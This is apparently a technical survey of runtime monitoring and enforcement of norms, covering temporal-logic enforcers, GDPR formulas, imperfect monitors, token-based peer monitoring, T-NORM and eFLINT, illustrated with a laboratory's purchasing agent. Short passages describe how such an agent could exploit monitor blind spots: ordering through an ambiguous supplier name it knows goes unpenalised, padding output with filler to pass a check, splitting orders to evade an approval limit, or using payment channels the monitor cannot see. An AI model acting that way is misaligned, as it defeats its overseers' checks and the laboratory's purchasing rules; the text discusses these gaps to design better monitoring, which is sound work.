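The middle part sets t to the total price of all orders so far with that date. A 24-hour limit on the "once" would instead count back from each order, so Monday morning's glassware would still count against the budget early on Tuesday. The sum includes each distinct combination of number, supplier and price once, so two 600-euro orders from the same supplier count separately only if their numbers differ. If the agent repeats an order after a timeout and the system reuses the number, the laboratory could pay twice while the formula counts one purchase.

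### Monday's trace under a monitor

Suppose the glassware came from Alfa and the reagent from Gamma, and the laboratory had only ever approved Alfa. The table gives a separate verdict for each order, with time in minutes.

| Time | Event | B | C | D₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 08:40 | order(1, Alfa, 4300) | Order 1 satisfied | Order 1 undecided | Order 1 satisfied |
| Monday 11:30 | order(2, Gamma, 600) | Order 2 violated | Order 2 undecided | Order 2 undecided |
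| Monday 12:10 | alert(2) | | | Order 2 satisfied |
| Tuesday 08:00 | file(1) | | Order 1 satisfied | |
| Tuesday 11:31 | None | | Order 2 violated | |

The monitor can decide Rule B at once because the rule depends only on the past. For Rule C, it has to wait for a record or the deadline. A record timestamped 11:30 would still be in time, so the violation is certain only at 11:31. Regular clock ticks let the monitor reach this verdict even though no event occurs.

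The verdicts on whole rules are less informative. The "always" in front of each formula covers every future order, so no rule is satisfied as a whole while the agent keeps running. Rule B is violated at 11:30 on Monday and stays violated whatever the agent does next.

### Events that an enforcer can suppress or cause

An enforcer's options depend on which kinds of events it can suppress and which it can cause. In Hublet and colleagues' model, the system consults the enforcer before performing an action that the enforcer can suppress. The system reports any other action after performing it, and the enforcer may respond by causing events. The enforcer may also cause events unprompted just before each clock tick.

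Formally, an enforcer E turns each trace σ into a trace E(σ). For a property P,

- E is sound if E(σ) ∈ P for every σ, and
- E is transparent if E(σ) = σ for every σ ∈ P.

A policy is enforceable if it has a sound enforcer, and transparently enforceable if it has one that is both sound and transparent. Hublet, Basin and Krstić stress in *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (2022) that which policies meet either definition depends on the enforcer's powers as well as on the formula.

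No program can decide enforceability for every MFOTL formula. WhyEnf, the tool that Hublet and colleagues built, uses a cautious set of rules instead. They work upwards from single events to determine whether the enforcer can make each part of a formula true or false:

- It can make ¬φ true if it can make φ false, and the reverse.
- It can make φ ∧ ψ true if it can make both parts true, and false if it can make either part false.
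- It can make φ → ψ true if it can make φ false or ψ true.
- It can make ◇[0, b] φ true if b is finite and it can make φ true.
- It cannot change anything in the past.

Rule B passes if the enforcer can suppress orders, and Rule C passes if it can cause records. In the worked example for WhyEnf, a user asks on day 10 for some data to be deleted, which the policy requires within 30 days. The enforcer stores the obligation "delete within 30 days". The next day it becomes "within 29 days", and so on. On day 40 the remaining time is zero, so the enforcer itself deletes the data. Similarly, it would file the reagent record at 11:30 on Tuesday, the last possible moment, without intervening before then.

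If the enforcer can suppress orders but cannot cause records, rule C is still enforceable, but not transparently. Because the agent might not record an order in time, the enforcer has to block every order that the agent doesn't record at the same moment, including orders the agent would have recorded an hour later.

To enforce D₁ without blocking the order, the enforcer must cause alerts, but to enforce D₂ it must suppress them. WhyEnf lets the enforcer cause or suppress each kind of event, but not both. The laboratory could get around this by giving the enforcer's own alerts a separate name and letting either kind of alert satisfy D₁.

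WhyEnf would reject rules B and E together for the same reason, since B requires it to suppress orders and E requires it to cause them. It would reject them even in a week when Alfa has plenty of reagent. It would accept rule E on its own, but the formula only requires an order for the reagent within four hours, with some number, supplier and price. Any values satisfy this, and the published algorithm always picks 0, so WhyEnf would place an absurd order from supplier 0 at a price of 0.

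These guarantees cover the events that the enforcer sees. They extend to the real system only if events arrive in the right order and the enforcer keeps up. The time between two clock ticks must exceed

δ_S + 2δ_C + δ_E,

where δ_S is the longest time the system needs to report events and carry out commands, δ_C the longest time a message takes, and δ_E the longest time the enforcer needs to decide. Developers also have to connect events to real actions, which is the subject of Hublet, Basin and colleagues, in *Instrumenting Runtime Enforcement* (2025). For rule C, someone has to write the code that produces a usable record when the enforcer issues the command file(2).

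### Duties without a deadline

Hublet and colleagues prove that only safety properties have transparent enforcers. An enforcer can still guarantee some liveness properties that no monitor can check. For example, it can enforce "delete all collected data eventually" by deleting whatever data is left after a fixed period, such as 90 days. Every resulting trace complies, but the enforcer isn't transparent, because it also acts on systems that would have deleted the data themselves on day 91.

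The laboratory could use the same method for a duty to file "eventually", but whoever configures the enforcer would then be setting a deadline that the rule's author left out.

### Data protection law as formulas

The most detailed tests of this approach use the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Hublet and colleagues took seven formulas that Emma Arfelt, David Basin and Søren Debois had used to monitor the log of a real system. Hublet's team assumed that an enforcer can suppress the use of data and can cause deletions, messages that inform users and notices to third parties, but can only observe the collection of data.

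| Principle | What the formula requires | Enforceable? |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Each use of data follows consent or a claimed legal ground | Transparently, by blocking the use |
| Consent | Each use follows a legal ground, or consent that the user hasn't revoked | Transparently, by blocking the use |
| Information | The system informs users before it collects their data or at the next time-point | Transparently, by informing them |
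| Deletion | The system deletes data within 30 days of a request | Transparently, by deleting it |
| Sharing | Third parties that received the data hear of the request within 30 days | Transparently, by notifying them |
| Storage limitation | The system eventually deletes all data it collects | Yes, but not transparently |
| Data minimisation | The system eventually uses all data it collects | No |

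Data minimisation cannot be enforced because the enforcer can neither prevent data from being collected nor cause it to be used. The formula is also weaker than the principle, since a company could satisfy it by using every piece of data once for something trivial.

The log covered 515 days and 5,630 events, some of which needed interpretation. For example, the researchers counted each "Abort" as both a withdrawal of consent and a request for deletion. The results therefore show what an enforcer could do with these formulas under these assumptions, but they don't establish compliance with the regulation.

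*Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* stays closer to the legal text. It starts from DAPRECO, a collection of 966 formulas that aims to cover most of the regulation and is written in a version of input/output logic. A program translated all the formulas into MFOTL, and the researchers then reworked the provisions that DAPRECO covers in Articles 5, 6, 7, 11, 12, 13 and 17. The paper reports an enforceability result only for Article 7(1), which requires a company that relies on consent to be able to demonstrate that the person consented.

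The translation exposed an error in DAPRECO's version, which created the duty only if the consent and the processing happened at the same moment. The corrected formula puts the operator "once" in front of the consent. Legal experts had validated the original, but the representation of time was apparently too complex for them to notice the mistake. The new study involved no legal experts, so nobody qualified has confirmed that the corrected formula captures the law.

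WhyEnf classified the corrected formula as transparently enforceable, assuming the system checks with the enforcer before it processes personal data. The system must also report its legal bases, the consent it has received and whether it can demonstrate that consent. Demonstrating consent is the hard part of Article 7(1), and the formula represents this as an event that the system reports about itself. Missing or false reports are a problem for any monitor.

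### Speed

*Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* compares four tools on 39 policies, using replayed logs on one desktop computer. Its own tool, EnfGuard, could handle all 39. MonPoly, a monitor rather than an enforcer, could handle 31, though some formulas had to be rewritten by hand. WhyEnf could handle 17, and EnfPoly, an older enforcer, could handle 7.

EnfGuard kept up in real time with all but one policy. On the GDPR's consent rule, it processed about 1,600 events a second and always responded within 2 milliseconds, while WhyEnf processed about 100 a second and took up to 30 milliseconds. Sums and other totals slowed EnfGuard down. On six fraud-detection rules that use them, it processed between 20 and 640 events a second and took up to 392 milliseconds to respond. MonPoly processed 5,120 events a second on the same rules.

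A purchasing agent that makes a few tool calls a minute is far below any of these rates, even under rule A. Correctness is a more serious concern, because WhyEnf gave wrong results on two policies for a data-collection system at Nokia. A proof that an algorithm is sound doesn't rule out bugs in its implementation.

Researchers have begun to apply rules of this kind to language-model agents. In an example from *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026), a user claims to have consented to marketing "yesterday", but the trace contains no such consent, so the monitor blocks the marketing email.

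### Deadlines that depend on data

The intervals in MFOTL are constants, so a formula can say "within 24 hours" but not "before the quote expires" if every quote has its own expiry time. Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) encountered this limitation in *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action*, where an emergency vehicle requests right of way at a traffic light. The roadside computer must decide before the vehicle arrives, so the deadline depends on the vehicle's distance divided by its speed. At 100 metres, the computer has 7.2 seconds if the vehicle is travelling at 50 km/h and 3.3 seconds at 110 km/h.

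They calculate the deadline outside the logic and attach it to the request as data. The monitor then only has to compare the time of the decision with the deadline. Nikou and colleagues remark that this leaves little for a temporal tool to do. The laboratory could do the same with quotes, but it would have to trust the program that calculates the deadlines. It would also lose the automatic countdown, since an enforcer like WhyEnf takes the time limit from the formula. If there are only a few possible deadlines, writing a separate formula for each avoids the problem.

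### Rules that change during a run

An agent may run for months, and its rules may change while it runs. *Policy Change for Treelike Monitors* (Hublet, Nevatia and Schneider, 2026) examines when a monitor can switch to a new rule using only what it has in memory. The alternative is to replay the whole trace, which takes time and is possible only if the trace was kept.

One example is a duty to notify users within 30 days, which a new law shortens to 15. The monitor can always switch to the shorter deadline, because it already stores how much time has passed since each unreported action, up to 30 days. Switching from 15 days to 30 may not work. Once 15 days have passed, the monitor only needs to store that the notice is late, so it may be unable to distinguish day 20 from day 35. In the extreme case, a monitor for a rule that is always true stores nothing and cannot switch to any rule that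 depends on the past. If the managers decide in June that the agent must never reorder an item it has returned, a monitor that didn't store returns can't apply the new rule to items returned in May.

A program can decide in advance whether a given switch is safe, at least for formulas that refer only to the past and contain no data variables. This problem is PSPACE-complete if the logic has no time limits. With time limits, it is EXPSPACE-complete, which is far harder, if time advances in whole units. If time is continuous, the worst-case running time grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. Because the check can be this hard, the laboratory would do better to keep the log.

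### What a formula leaves out

*Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* translated each DAPRECO norm into an ordinary implication, which changes what counts as respecting the norm. "If the agent orders, it files a record" is logically equivalent to "if the agent won't file a record, it doesn't order", so an enforcer may satisfy rule C by blocking orders. Similarly, Article 7(1) requires companies to be able to demonstrate consent, and the enforcer ensures compliance by stopping the processing. A regulator may well want this, but the laboratory would run out of the reagent because of missing paperwork, which none of its rules call for.

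The formula for rule C also does not specify who has the duty to file the record. If the enforcer files it at the last minute, the trace complies, and the verdict does not show that the agent neglected its duty. The laboratory can add the agent's name to the event, but then the enforcer can no longer fulfil the duty on the agent's behalf. The formula also does not guarantee that the agent will have permission to file, which is what an accountability check tests.

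A formula divides traces into those that satisfy it and those that violate it, and doesn't rank the traces within either group. If the laboratory joins B and D into one formula, an unapproved order gets the same verdict whether the agent sends a prompt alert or conceals the order. Separate monitors for each rule distinguish the two cases, but the formulas don't mark the alert as a remedy for the order. The laboratory has to record that link elsewhere, for example in the reparation chains of defeasible logic.

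Permissions are lost in temporal logic because they rule out no traces. Under "the agent may order from Alfa", the agent complies whether it orders from Alfa or not. The laboratory can add an emergency exception to rule B, but the monitor then checks only a longer condition. It can't report that one rule allowed an order that another forbade, or which rule took priority.

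## Monitors that observe only part of what agents do

The temporal formula for rule B compares the supplier in each order with the laboratory's approved list. This works only if the log and the list identify suppliers in the same way. Suppose the list identifies suppliers by legal entity, because the laboratory signs contracts with companies, but the log records only the trading name on the supplier's website. Two companies trade as "Labora", an approved supplier and a reseller that isn't on the list. When the agent orders from Labora, the trace doesn't show whether the order broke rule B. A longer trace wouldn't help, because the log never records which of the two companies received the order.

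### What a monitor can tell apart

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014), in *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, treat a monitor as a finite set Φ of yes-or-no questions that it can ask about the state of a system. Two states are indistinguishable if every question has the same answer in both. Two histories are indistinguishable if their states are, position by position. The monitor therefore sorts histories into groups whose members look alike, and it has three possible verdicts on a history:

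- **Violated:** every history in the group violates the norm.
- **Obeyed:** no history in the group violates it.
- **Undefined:** some histories in the group violate it and others don't.

A monitor is perfect for a norm if it never returns "undefined". Bulling and colleagues (2013), as summarised by Dastani and colleagues, call a monitor sufficient if it always correctly detects a violation. The two definitions coincide here because a monitor is insufficient exactly when it cannot distinguish some violating history from a compliant one. Deciding whether a monitor is sufficient is no harder than model checking for linear temporal logic, which is PSPACE-complete.

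Whether a monitor is sufficient depends on the norm. A log with trading names and prices is sufficient for rule A, which needs only the prices, but insufficient for rule B. Adding questions to Φ may shrink the undefined group and never enlarges it. If the log also contained each supplier's company registration number, the monitor would be sufficient for B. But extra questions can be expensive or impossible to answer, and the 2014 paper is about what to do in those cases.

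### Replacing the norm

The method works on conditional norms with deadlines. An obligation (c, O(φ), d) becomes active when c holds, and an agent violates it if d arrives before φ does. A prohibition (c, F(φ), d) becomes active in the same way, and an agent violates it by bringing about φ before d. For each component, a program builds two substitutes out of the questions in Φ. The inner approximation φ⁻ holds only when the answers guarantee φ. The outer approximation φ⁺ holds whenever the answers leave φ possible. A background theory supplies the connections, such as which companies use which trading name. The replacements are

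(c, O(φ), d) → (c⁻, O(φ⁺), d⁻)

(c, F(φ), d) → (c⁻, F(φ⁻), d⁺).

The new norm resolves every uncertainty in the agent's favour. A duty starts only when its trigger has certainly occurred, counts as done if the agent may have done it, and runs out only when the deadline has certainly passed. A ban covers only acts that are certainly of the forbidden kind, and it ends as soon as it may have expired. Anything that violates the new norm also violates the old one, so the monitor never reports a false violation. Alechina and colleagues prove that, among the norms the monitor can fully check, no other replacement with this property catches more violations.

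Their example is a 60 mph speed limit and a camera that can tell only whether a car is going faster than 70, which in effect makes the limit 70. If three cars pass at 60, 70 and 80 mph, the camera catches the one at 80, misses the one at 70 and raises no false alarm.

Suppose the laboratory's agent places 100 orders. Seventy go to Alfa, a name that only an approved company uses, and ten go to Gamma, a name that only an unapproved company uses. The other 20 go to Labora, and of these, 14 reach the approved company and six reach the reseller. The ten orders to Gamma and the six to the reseller are violations, for a total of 16.

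| Rule the monitor checks | Orders flagged | Violations missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient: no orders from a name that only unapproved companies use | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Strict: no orders from a name that any unapproved company uses | 30 | 0 | 14 |

The lenient rule is the optimal replacement as the proof defines it. The strict rule uses φ⁺ where the lenient one uses φ⁻. The better choice depends on what happens after a flag. If the agent loses credit for each flag, the lenient rule is fairer. If a flag blocks the order, the strict rule stops 14 lawful purchases, and one of them could be the critical reagent. The laboratory could also keep rule B as it is and send every "undefined" verdict to a person, who would find all 16 violations but would have to look up 20 companies.

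The uncertainty also affects rule D. The duty to alert the compliance officer starts with an order from an unapproved supplier. Because c⁻ requires certainty that such an order occurred, none of the six reseller orders creates a duty that the monitor will check. The ban on needless alerts applies only after an order that is certainly lawful, so it doesn't cover Labora orders either. The monitor therefore accepts either an alert or silence after any Labora order.

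Alechina and colleagues want the replacement norms to be explicit, partly so that agents that reason about norms know which ones are in force. Explicit replacements are riskier with an agent that plans its own steps, because they show exactly what the monitor cannot observe. An agent looking for the cheapest reagent could work out that orders from Labora are never penalized. It seems safer to leave rule B in the agent's instructions and use the lenient replacement only to decide on penalties.

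The definition also requires the replacement to be correct in every system that fits the background theory, not just in the behaviour seen so far. Even if every Labora order under 50 euros so far has reached the approved company, the method won't use price as a clue. This caution is appropriate for an agent that may take routes nobody has observed. The guarantee depends on the theory being true, so an outdated company register can cause false alarms again.

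To construct the replacement, the program considers up to 2^|Φ| combinations of answers, which is more than a million for 20 questions. Alechina and colleagues prove that this problem is at least as hard as interpolation, which takes a valid implication φ → ψ and finds a formula that follows from φ, implies ψ and uses only the vocabulary they share. Under a standard assumption in cryptography, some of these formulas are exponentially long, so no algorithm can always construct the replacement quickly. But the laboratory needs to construct it only when it writes or changes a rule. Checking a conditional norm afterwards takes time proportional to the length of the history, and the monitor has to remember only whether the norm is active.

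### Agents that monitor one another

Looking up the company behind every Labora order takes work, whether a person or a program does it. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) has the agents do this work for each other. Fines can't fund the checking, because an agent that owes money can leave an open system and rejoin under another name, so the mechanism uses tokens instead.

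The running example is a website where agents post content. A post is worth 1 to the agent that submits it, and checking one costs the checker α, which is between 0 and 1. At first, violations are accidents that occur with probability b. Each post goes through these steps:

1. The submitting agent gives one token to a randomly chosen agent that isn't already at the maximum holding.
2. Every other agent with fewer than k tokens volunteers to check the post, and a random draw picks one of them.
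3. If the post complies, the system publishes it. If it doesn't, the system discards it, and a randomly chosen agent that has enough tokens pays the checker 1/b tokens.

If one post in 20 is bad, a checker who finds one earns 20 tokens, so each check earns an average of one token, the price of a post. Agents pay each other so that the total number of tokens stays constant. If the system collected the fees and paid the rewards, the agents could end up by chance with so many tokens that nobody volunteers to check, or so few that nobody can post.

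The guarantee is an approximate Nash equilibrium. For any small ε, if there are enough agents and they care enough about the future, there is a threshold k at which no agent gains more than ε by departing from the strategy while the others follow it. In this equilibrium, every post is subject to a check, and no violation gets through. The full version, *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2018), reports simulations in which about 1,000 agents were enough to keep the distribution of tokens stable.

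Perfect enforcement can't last when agents break rules deliberately. Suppose an uncaught bad post is worth κ > 1 to its author, a good post is worth 1, and checkers catch every bad post. Then nobody submits bad posts, so checkers earn nothing and stop checking, and bad posts become profitable again. The system needs a few violations to keep its checkers paid, so it checks only a share 1 − 1/κ of posts, chosen after the agent has submitted. With κ = 4 it checks 75%, and a bad post is worth 4 × 0.25 = 1 on average, the same as a good one. The designer picks a tolerable rate β* of bad submissions and sets the reward for catching one at 1/β*. If the observed rate β drifts from the target, the share checked becomes 1 − β*/(βκ). With a target of 1% and an observed rate of 2%, the system checks 87.5% of posts, and a bad post is worth only 0.5 on average.

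In another equilibrium, nobody volunteers and every post goes up unchecked. Alechina and colleagues suggest that the system announce the intended strategy and ask agents to follow it, which works if enough of them do. New agents start with no tokens, so an agent gains nothing by leaving and rejoining. When violations are deliberate, agents could collude, because posts are signed and a checker could recognize a partner's bad post and approve it. The 2018 paper adapts the mechanism to resist coalitions up to a given size.

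Rule B fits this scheme well. A helper agent could look up the legal entity before an order goes out, and an entry in the company register is evidence that anyone can verify quickly. But the scheme covers only prohibitions on single actions that the system can block in advance, so it can't handle rule A's daily total or an agent's failure to file a record under rule C. It also relies on a large population of agents that want tokens for their own purposes, which a laboratory with three helpers working towards the same goal doesn't have.

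### Active, fulfilled or violated

Dastani and colleagues observe that most architectures for normative systems treat the monitor as an abstract component that hardly anyone builds. One framework with a working prototype is T-NORM, which Fornara, Roshankish and Colombetti (2021) present in *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions*. Their main example is a Milan traffic rule: whoever drives into the restricted zone between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. must pay 6 euros within 24 hours. Rule C has the same shape, and in a simplified version of their notation it reads:

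```
ON an order ?e1 by ?agent
THEN COMPUTE ?deadline = time of ?e1 + 24 hours
     CREATE a duty ?d for ?agent
     ON a record ?e2 of order ?e1 BEFORE ?deadline
     THEN ?agent fulfils ?d
     ELSE ?agent violates ?d
```

The norm's author states which sequence of events fulfils it and which violates it, without using the word "obligation". Swapping the two outcomes turns a duty into a ban.

Each norm translates into three if-then rules, which run whenever a new event arrives. The first creates the duty and its deadline, and makes the duty active, when the agent places an order. The second marks the duty as fulfilled if a matching record arrives in time. The third marks it as violated if the deadline, which the system also treats as an event, arrives before a matching record does.

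Exceptions are separate rules with a higher priority, so nobody has to edit a norm already in force. For instance, ambulances never incur the Milan charge. An unrelated event can also suspend a norm, as when a fire allows people in quarantine to leave the house.

Before the if-then rules run, an OWL reasoner adds the facts that follow from the recorded events. OWL is a standard language for describing classes of things and their relations. If playing an audio file implies using it, a ban on using the file also covers playing it. The Milan norm also requires looking up a car's owner, because the event identifies only the vehicle. A similar lookup could find the legal entity behind a trading name, if only one company uses that name.

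OWL does not treat a missing fact as false, so it can't conclude that somebody failed to pay. The if-then rules do draw that conclusion, which may be wrong when the log is incomplete. If the agent files its record in a system that doesn't report to the monitor, T-NORM reports a violation that didn't happen. If the agent does something prohibited in that system, the same gap hides a real violation. Mellema and Dignum (2022), in *Linking sanctions to norms in practice*, define violations by acting and violations by omission separately. A laboratory with an incomplete log has reason to do the same, because it can trust a recorded breach of rule B more than a reported breach of rule C.

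### What better sensing can fix

Better sensing can reveal many events that the monitor would otherwise miss. The laboratory can connect the monitor to its card account and put a sensor on the reagent shelf. Each addition costs money, and Krzisch, Oren and Meneguzzi, in *Bounded-Monitor Placement in Normative Environments*, study which monitors to install on a limited budget. A road authority, for example, can trade accuracy for coverage by buying many rough speed cameras, which catch only the fastest drivers, instead of a few accurate ones. But people can monitor only the channels they know about, and an agent that discovers its own tools may find others. The laboratory therefore also needs access control to restrict which means of payment the agent can reach.

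Vague terms cause a different problem, which full observation doesn't solve. Suppose rule D required "adequate notice" to the compliance officer. A monitor with the full text of the agent's message and its arrival time still couldn't determine whether one sentence on page nine of a weekly report is adequate. Alechina, Dastani and Logan mention a university rule that lecturers must return proper feedback by a deadline. A program can't easily judge whether feedback is proper, but it can check for a grade and a minimum amount of text on each part of the work. If all proper feedback has these features, a message without them breaks the rule, but a message with them may still be useless, for example if an agent that knows the test has used filler to pass it.

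*Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) extends the token scheme to communities such as Wikipedia, where the standards need interpretation and no decisive evidence exists. A random committee votes on each contribution. A member who disagrees with the majority loses a token, and one who joins a majority in finding a violation earns a reward. Members who vote without reading the contribution lose tokens on average, whichever way they vote. If each member misjudges one case in ten, a committee of ten keeps the chance of a wrong majority below 0.05%.

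That figure assumes that committee members make mistakes independently. Ten copies of one language model would probably misread a message in the same way, so a committee of them could agree unanimously on a wrong answer. Even a good committee establishes only what most of the community would say, although a term like "adequate" may have no meaning beyond that.

Intentions are the hardest to monitor. Dastani and colleagues note that an agent's deliberation shows only through its actions, so norms about deliberation require access to the agent's internal state. None of the laboratory's rules mentions a motive, but many real purchasing policies do, for example by forbidding buyers to split an order to avoid an approval limit. Even in a complete purchase log, two orders of 2,500 euros an hour apart look the same whether the agent was evading the limit or had forgotten something. A language model's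 written explanation of its reasoning is extra evidence, but the agent under suspicion wrote it. The laboratory can avoid the question by counting all orders to one supplier within 24 hours as a single order. A monitor can check that rule, though it also applies to an agent that merely forgot something.

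## eFLINT, a language that separates permission from power

When the agent ordered the reagent from Gamma at 11:30 on Monday, it broke rule B and left the laboratory owing Gamma 600 euros. A monitor for rule B reports the breach but does not record the debt. eFLINT can record both. It grew out of work by van Binsbergen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *eFLINT*, on turning laws, contracts and internal policies into specifications that a program can run. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller, 2026) discusses the current version.

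### Duties with claimants, powers with liabilities

eFLINT's design follows Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld, an American jurist who argued in 1913 and 1917 that legal positions are relations between people. If one person has a duty to do something, another has a claim that it be done. If one person has a power to change rights and duties by an act, another has a liability, meaning the change binds them.

Every duty in eFLINT therefore has a holder and a claimant. Rule C gives the agent a duty to file a record but doesn't specify who can demand it. In the 2020 design, the program that runs the specification notifies the holder and the claimant when a duty arises or is violated. The claimant can start a timer for the deadline, and may also have the power to report a violation to an authority that can impose a penalty.

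### Facts and transitions

A specification consists of type declarations. Facts are statements such as "Alfa is approved". Acts have an actor, conditions and effects. Events, such as the passing of a deadline, change the facts without an actor. Duties are facts with a holder, a claimant and violation conditions. Derivation rules add facts that follow from others. For example, a person affiliated with a member institution counts as a researcher.

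The program keeps a finite knowledge base K. Suppose an actor performs action a, which creates the facts C(a) and terminates the facts T(a). In simplified form, the next knowledge base is

K′ = (K ∖ T(a)) ∪ C(a),

and the derivation rules then add whatever follows from it. Acts and duties are also facts, so one act can create a duty for someone or make another act available to them. This is how eFLINT represents power, which *Automating Compliance in Government Organisations using eFLINT* (2024) describes as the ability to give actors permissions or duties, or remove them.

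There are two kinds of violation:

- An action is enabled if it holds in the current state and all its preconditions are true. Performing an action that isn't enabled is an action violation.
- A duty is violated while it is in force and at least one of its violation conditions is true.

The formula for K′ doesn't depend on whether a is enabled, so a prohibited action still has its effects. Earlier versions of the language required the keyword Force to get this behavior. Van Binsbergen and colleagues made it the default to separate permission from power.

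### An order that is prohibited and binding

The purchasing agent is able to order from Gamma if Gamma's website accepts its card. It has permission if Gamma is an approved supplier, and it has the power to buy on the laboratory's behalf if its order binds the laboratory to pay. In eFLINT, ability applies to physical actions, such as submitting a web form, and a specification can make submitting the form count as placing an order. Conditions on the physical action limit the agent's ability, preconditions on the order limit its permission, and conditions on the order's effects limit its power.

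Permission and power can vary independently. Suppose a helper agent has no authority to sign for the laboratory:

| | Binds the laboratory | Doesn't bind the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| **Permitted** | The agent orders from Alfa | The helper sends Alfa an order form |
| **Prohibited** | The agent orders from Gamma | The helper sends Gamma an order form |

A language with only "allow" and "deny" cannot distinguish these four situations. If it records the agent's order from Gamma as allowed, it omits the breach. If it records the order as denied, it cannot state that the laboratory must pay. Irwin and colleagues' model can attach a duty to pay to an allowed order, but it then treats the order as lawful. A separate log could record both the breach and the debt, but no rule in the language could refer to them.

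The distinction between permission and power is necessary when an agent can place orders through a channel the policy engine doesn't control, or when managers prefer to let some breaches through and deal with them afterwards. If the engine reliably blocks every prohibited order, the distinction doesn't matter, because no debt arises.

### Rules B, C and D in eFLINT

The following specification lists all agents, suppliers and order numbers in advance, to keep the example small:

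```
Fact agent       Identified by Buyer, Helper
Fact lab         Identified by Lab
Fact officer     Identified by Officer
Fact supplier    Identified by Alfa, Gamma
Fact order       Identified by 1..2
Fact approved    Identified by supplier
Fact signatory   Identified by agent
Fact record-late Identified by order
Fact alert-late  Identified by order

Act place-order Actor agent Related to order, supplier
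  Holds when True
  Conditioned by approved(supplier)
  Creates pay(lab, supplier, order) When signatory(agent)
        , record(agent, lab, order)
        , alert(agent, officer, order) When Not(approved(supplier))

Duty pay    Holder lab   Claimant supplier Related to order
Duty record Holder agent Claimant lab      Related to order
  Violated when record-late(order)
Duty alert  Holder agent Claimant officer  Related to order
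  Violated when alert-late(order)

Act file-record Actor agent Related to lab, order
  Holds when record(agent, lab, order)
  Terminates record(agent, lab, order)

Act send-alert Actor agent Related to officer, order
  Holds when alert(agent, officer, order)
  Terminates alert(agent, officer, order)
```

The line that starts with "Conditioned by" is rule B. The condition on signatories limits the power to create a debt but does not affect permission. Rule C is the duty called "record". Rule D consists of the duty called "alert" and the condition under which "send-alert" holds. That condition makes sending an alert a violation unless the agent has a duty to send one.

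Monday's trace becomes a scenario, in which a plus sign adds a fact:

```
+signatory(Buyer). +approved(Alfa).
place-order(Buyer, 1, Alfa).     // Monday 08:40
place-order(Buyer, 2, Gamma).    // Monday 11:30
send-alert(Buyer, Officer, 2).   // Monday 12:10
file-record(Buyer, Lab, 1).      // Tuesday 08:00
+record-late(2).                 // Tuesday 11:31
```

Applying the language's definitions step by step gives these results:

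| Time | Change in duties | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 08:40 | The laboratory must pay Alfa, and the agent must record order 1 | None |
| Monday 11:30 | The laboratory must pay Gamma, and the agent must record order 2 and send an alert | Action: place-order(Buyer, 2, Gamma) |
| Monday 12:10 | The duty to send an alert ends | None |
| Tuesday 08:00 | The duty to record order 1 ends | None |
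| Tuesday 11:31 | None | Duty: record(Buyer, Lab, 2) |

In the output format of the 2020 prototype, the last violation reads "violated duty!: record(Buyer,Lab,2)". The duty to pay Gamma remains in force whatever the managers decide about the breach.

Under this specification, an alert sent after 90 minutes is late but permitted, because the duty continues until the agent fulfils it. The temporal formulas for rule D didn't specify this. A second alert about the same order, however, would count as a false alarm, which the managers probably don't intend.

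Specifications can grow through extensions, but another precondition can only narrow a permission, because an action must satisfy all its preconditions. Since one derivation rule is enough to make an act hold, adding another can widen the permission. To allow for emergencies, the laboratory can move "approved(supplier)" from the precondition to the "Holds when" clause and later add a second clause that permits orders from any supplier during a shortage. The order from Gamma would then be lawful and would still create the duty to send an alert, as rule D requires.

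Without that exception, eFLINT can't resolve the conflict between rules B and E. If E were a duty, the specification would show on Monday that the agent has to order the reagent but has no permission to do so. Van Binsbergen and colleagues acknowledge that eFLINT has no way to prioritize one norm over another. It treats a prohibition as the absence of a permission, so it can't represent two explicit rules that disagree.

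### Interpretation and qualification

The scenario assumes that somebody has already translated the rules and events correctly. Van Binsbergen and colleagues divide the work into three processes. Interpretation turns a text into formal norms. Qualification gives physical events an institutional meaning. For example, a raised arm is a request to speak in a classroom but a bid at an auction. Assessment, the only process that eFLINT automates, compares the qualified events with the norms.

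The other two processes involve judgement, and people may dispute the results. Contract law determines whether Gamma can demand payment, and the specification above assumes that it can. The laboratory also has to decide whether clicking "request a quote" counts as an order.

A specification can leave a vague term open until someone applies it. Article 16 of the GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected "without undue delay". In the 2020 specification, the company violates its duty if the fact "undue-rectification-delay" is true, and someone has to establish that fact outside the language, possibly with a timer. The laboratory could treat "adequate notice" to the compliance officer the same way, so that the specification shows where human judgement is needed.

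By default, eFLINT treats a missing fact as false. Facts can instead be declared "open", which means that their truth may be unknown. If "approved" were open and the knowledge base contained nothing about Gamma, the program would stop and request an answer, for example from the laboratory's supplier register.

### Access rights derived from an agreement

The specification can also act as an access-control policy. *Dynamic generation of access control policies from social policies* (van Binsbergen, Kebede and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a European registry for a rare childhood brain cancer. Hospitals contribute patient data, and researchers can apply to use it. The GDPR, the registry's agreement and the rules for reading and writing files each have their own specification, and extensions connect them.

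Under one extension, making a dataset available also counts as collecting personal data from every patient in it. Sharing the dataset must then satisfy the conditions for both actions, so the hospital has no permission to share it if even one patient hasn't consented. Another extension lets researchers read a dataset if a committee has approved their institution's project and selected that dataset for it. By selecting the dataset, the committee exercises a power that changes the researchers' access rights without an administrator editing a list.

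Van Binsbergen and colleagues simulated a hospital sharing data and a researcher requesting it. A reasoner at the hospital decides on the hospital's request to share, and another alongside the registry decides on the researcher's request. Each reasoner checks whether the action is enabled and grants or refuses access accordingly. The decision is reliable only if the information supplied is accurate, including whether each patient has consented and whether someone has properly replaced the patients' names with codes.

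*Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (2025) also uses eFLINT, partly to combine the GDPR with data-sharing agreements that give duties and permissions to particular parties. It notes that any language based on description logic could have been used instead, given a program to classify the language's concepts.

### Eleven systems that use eFLINT

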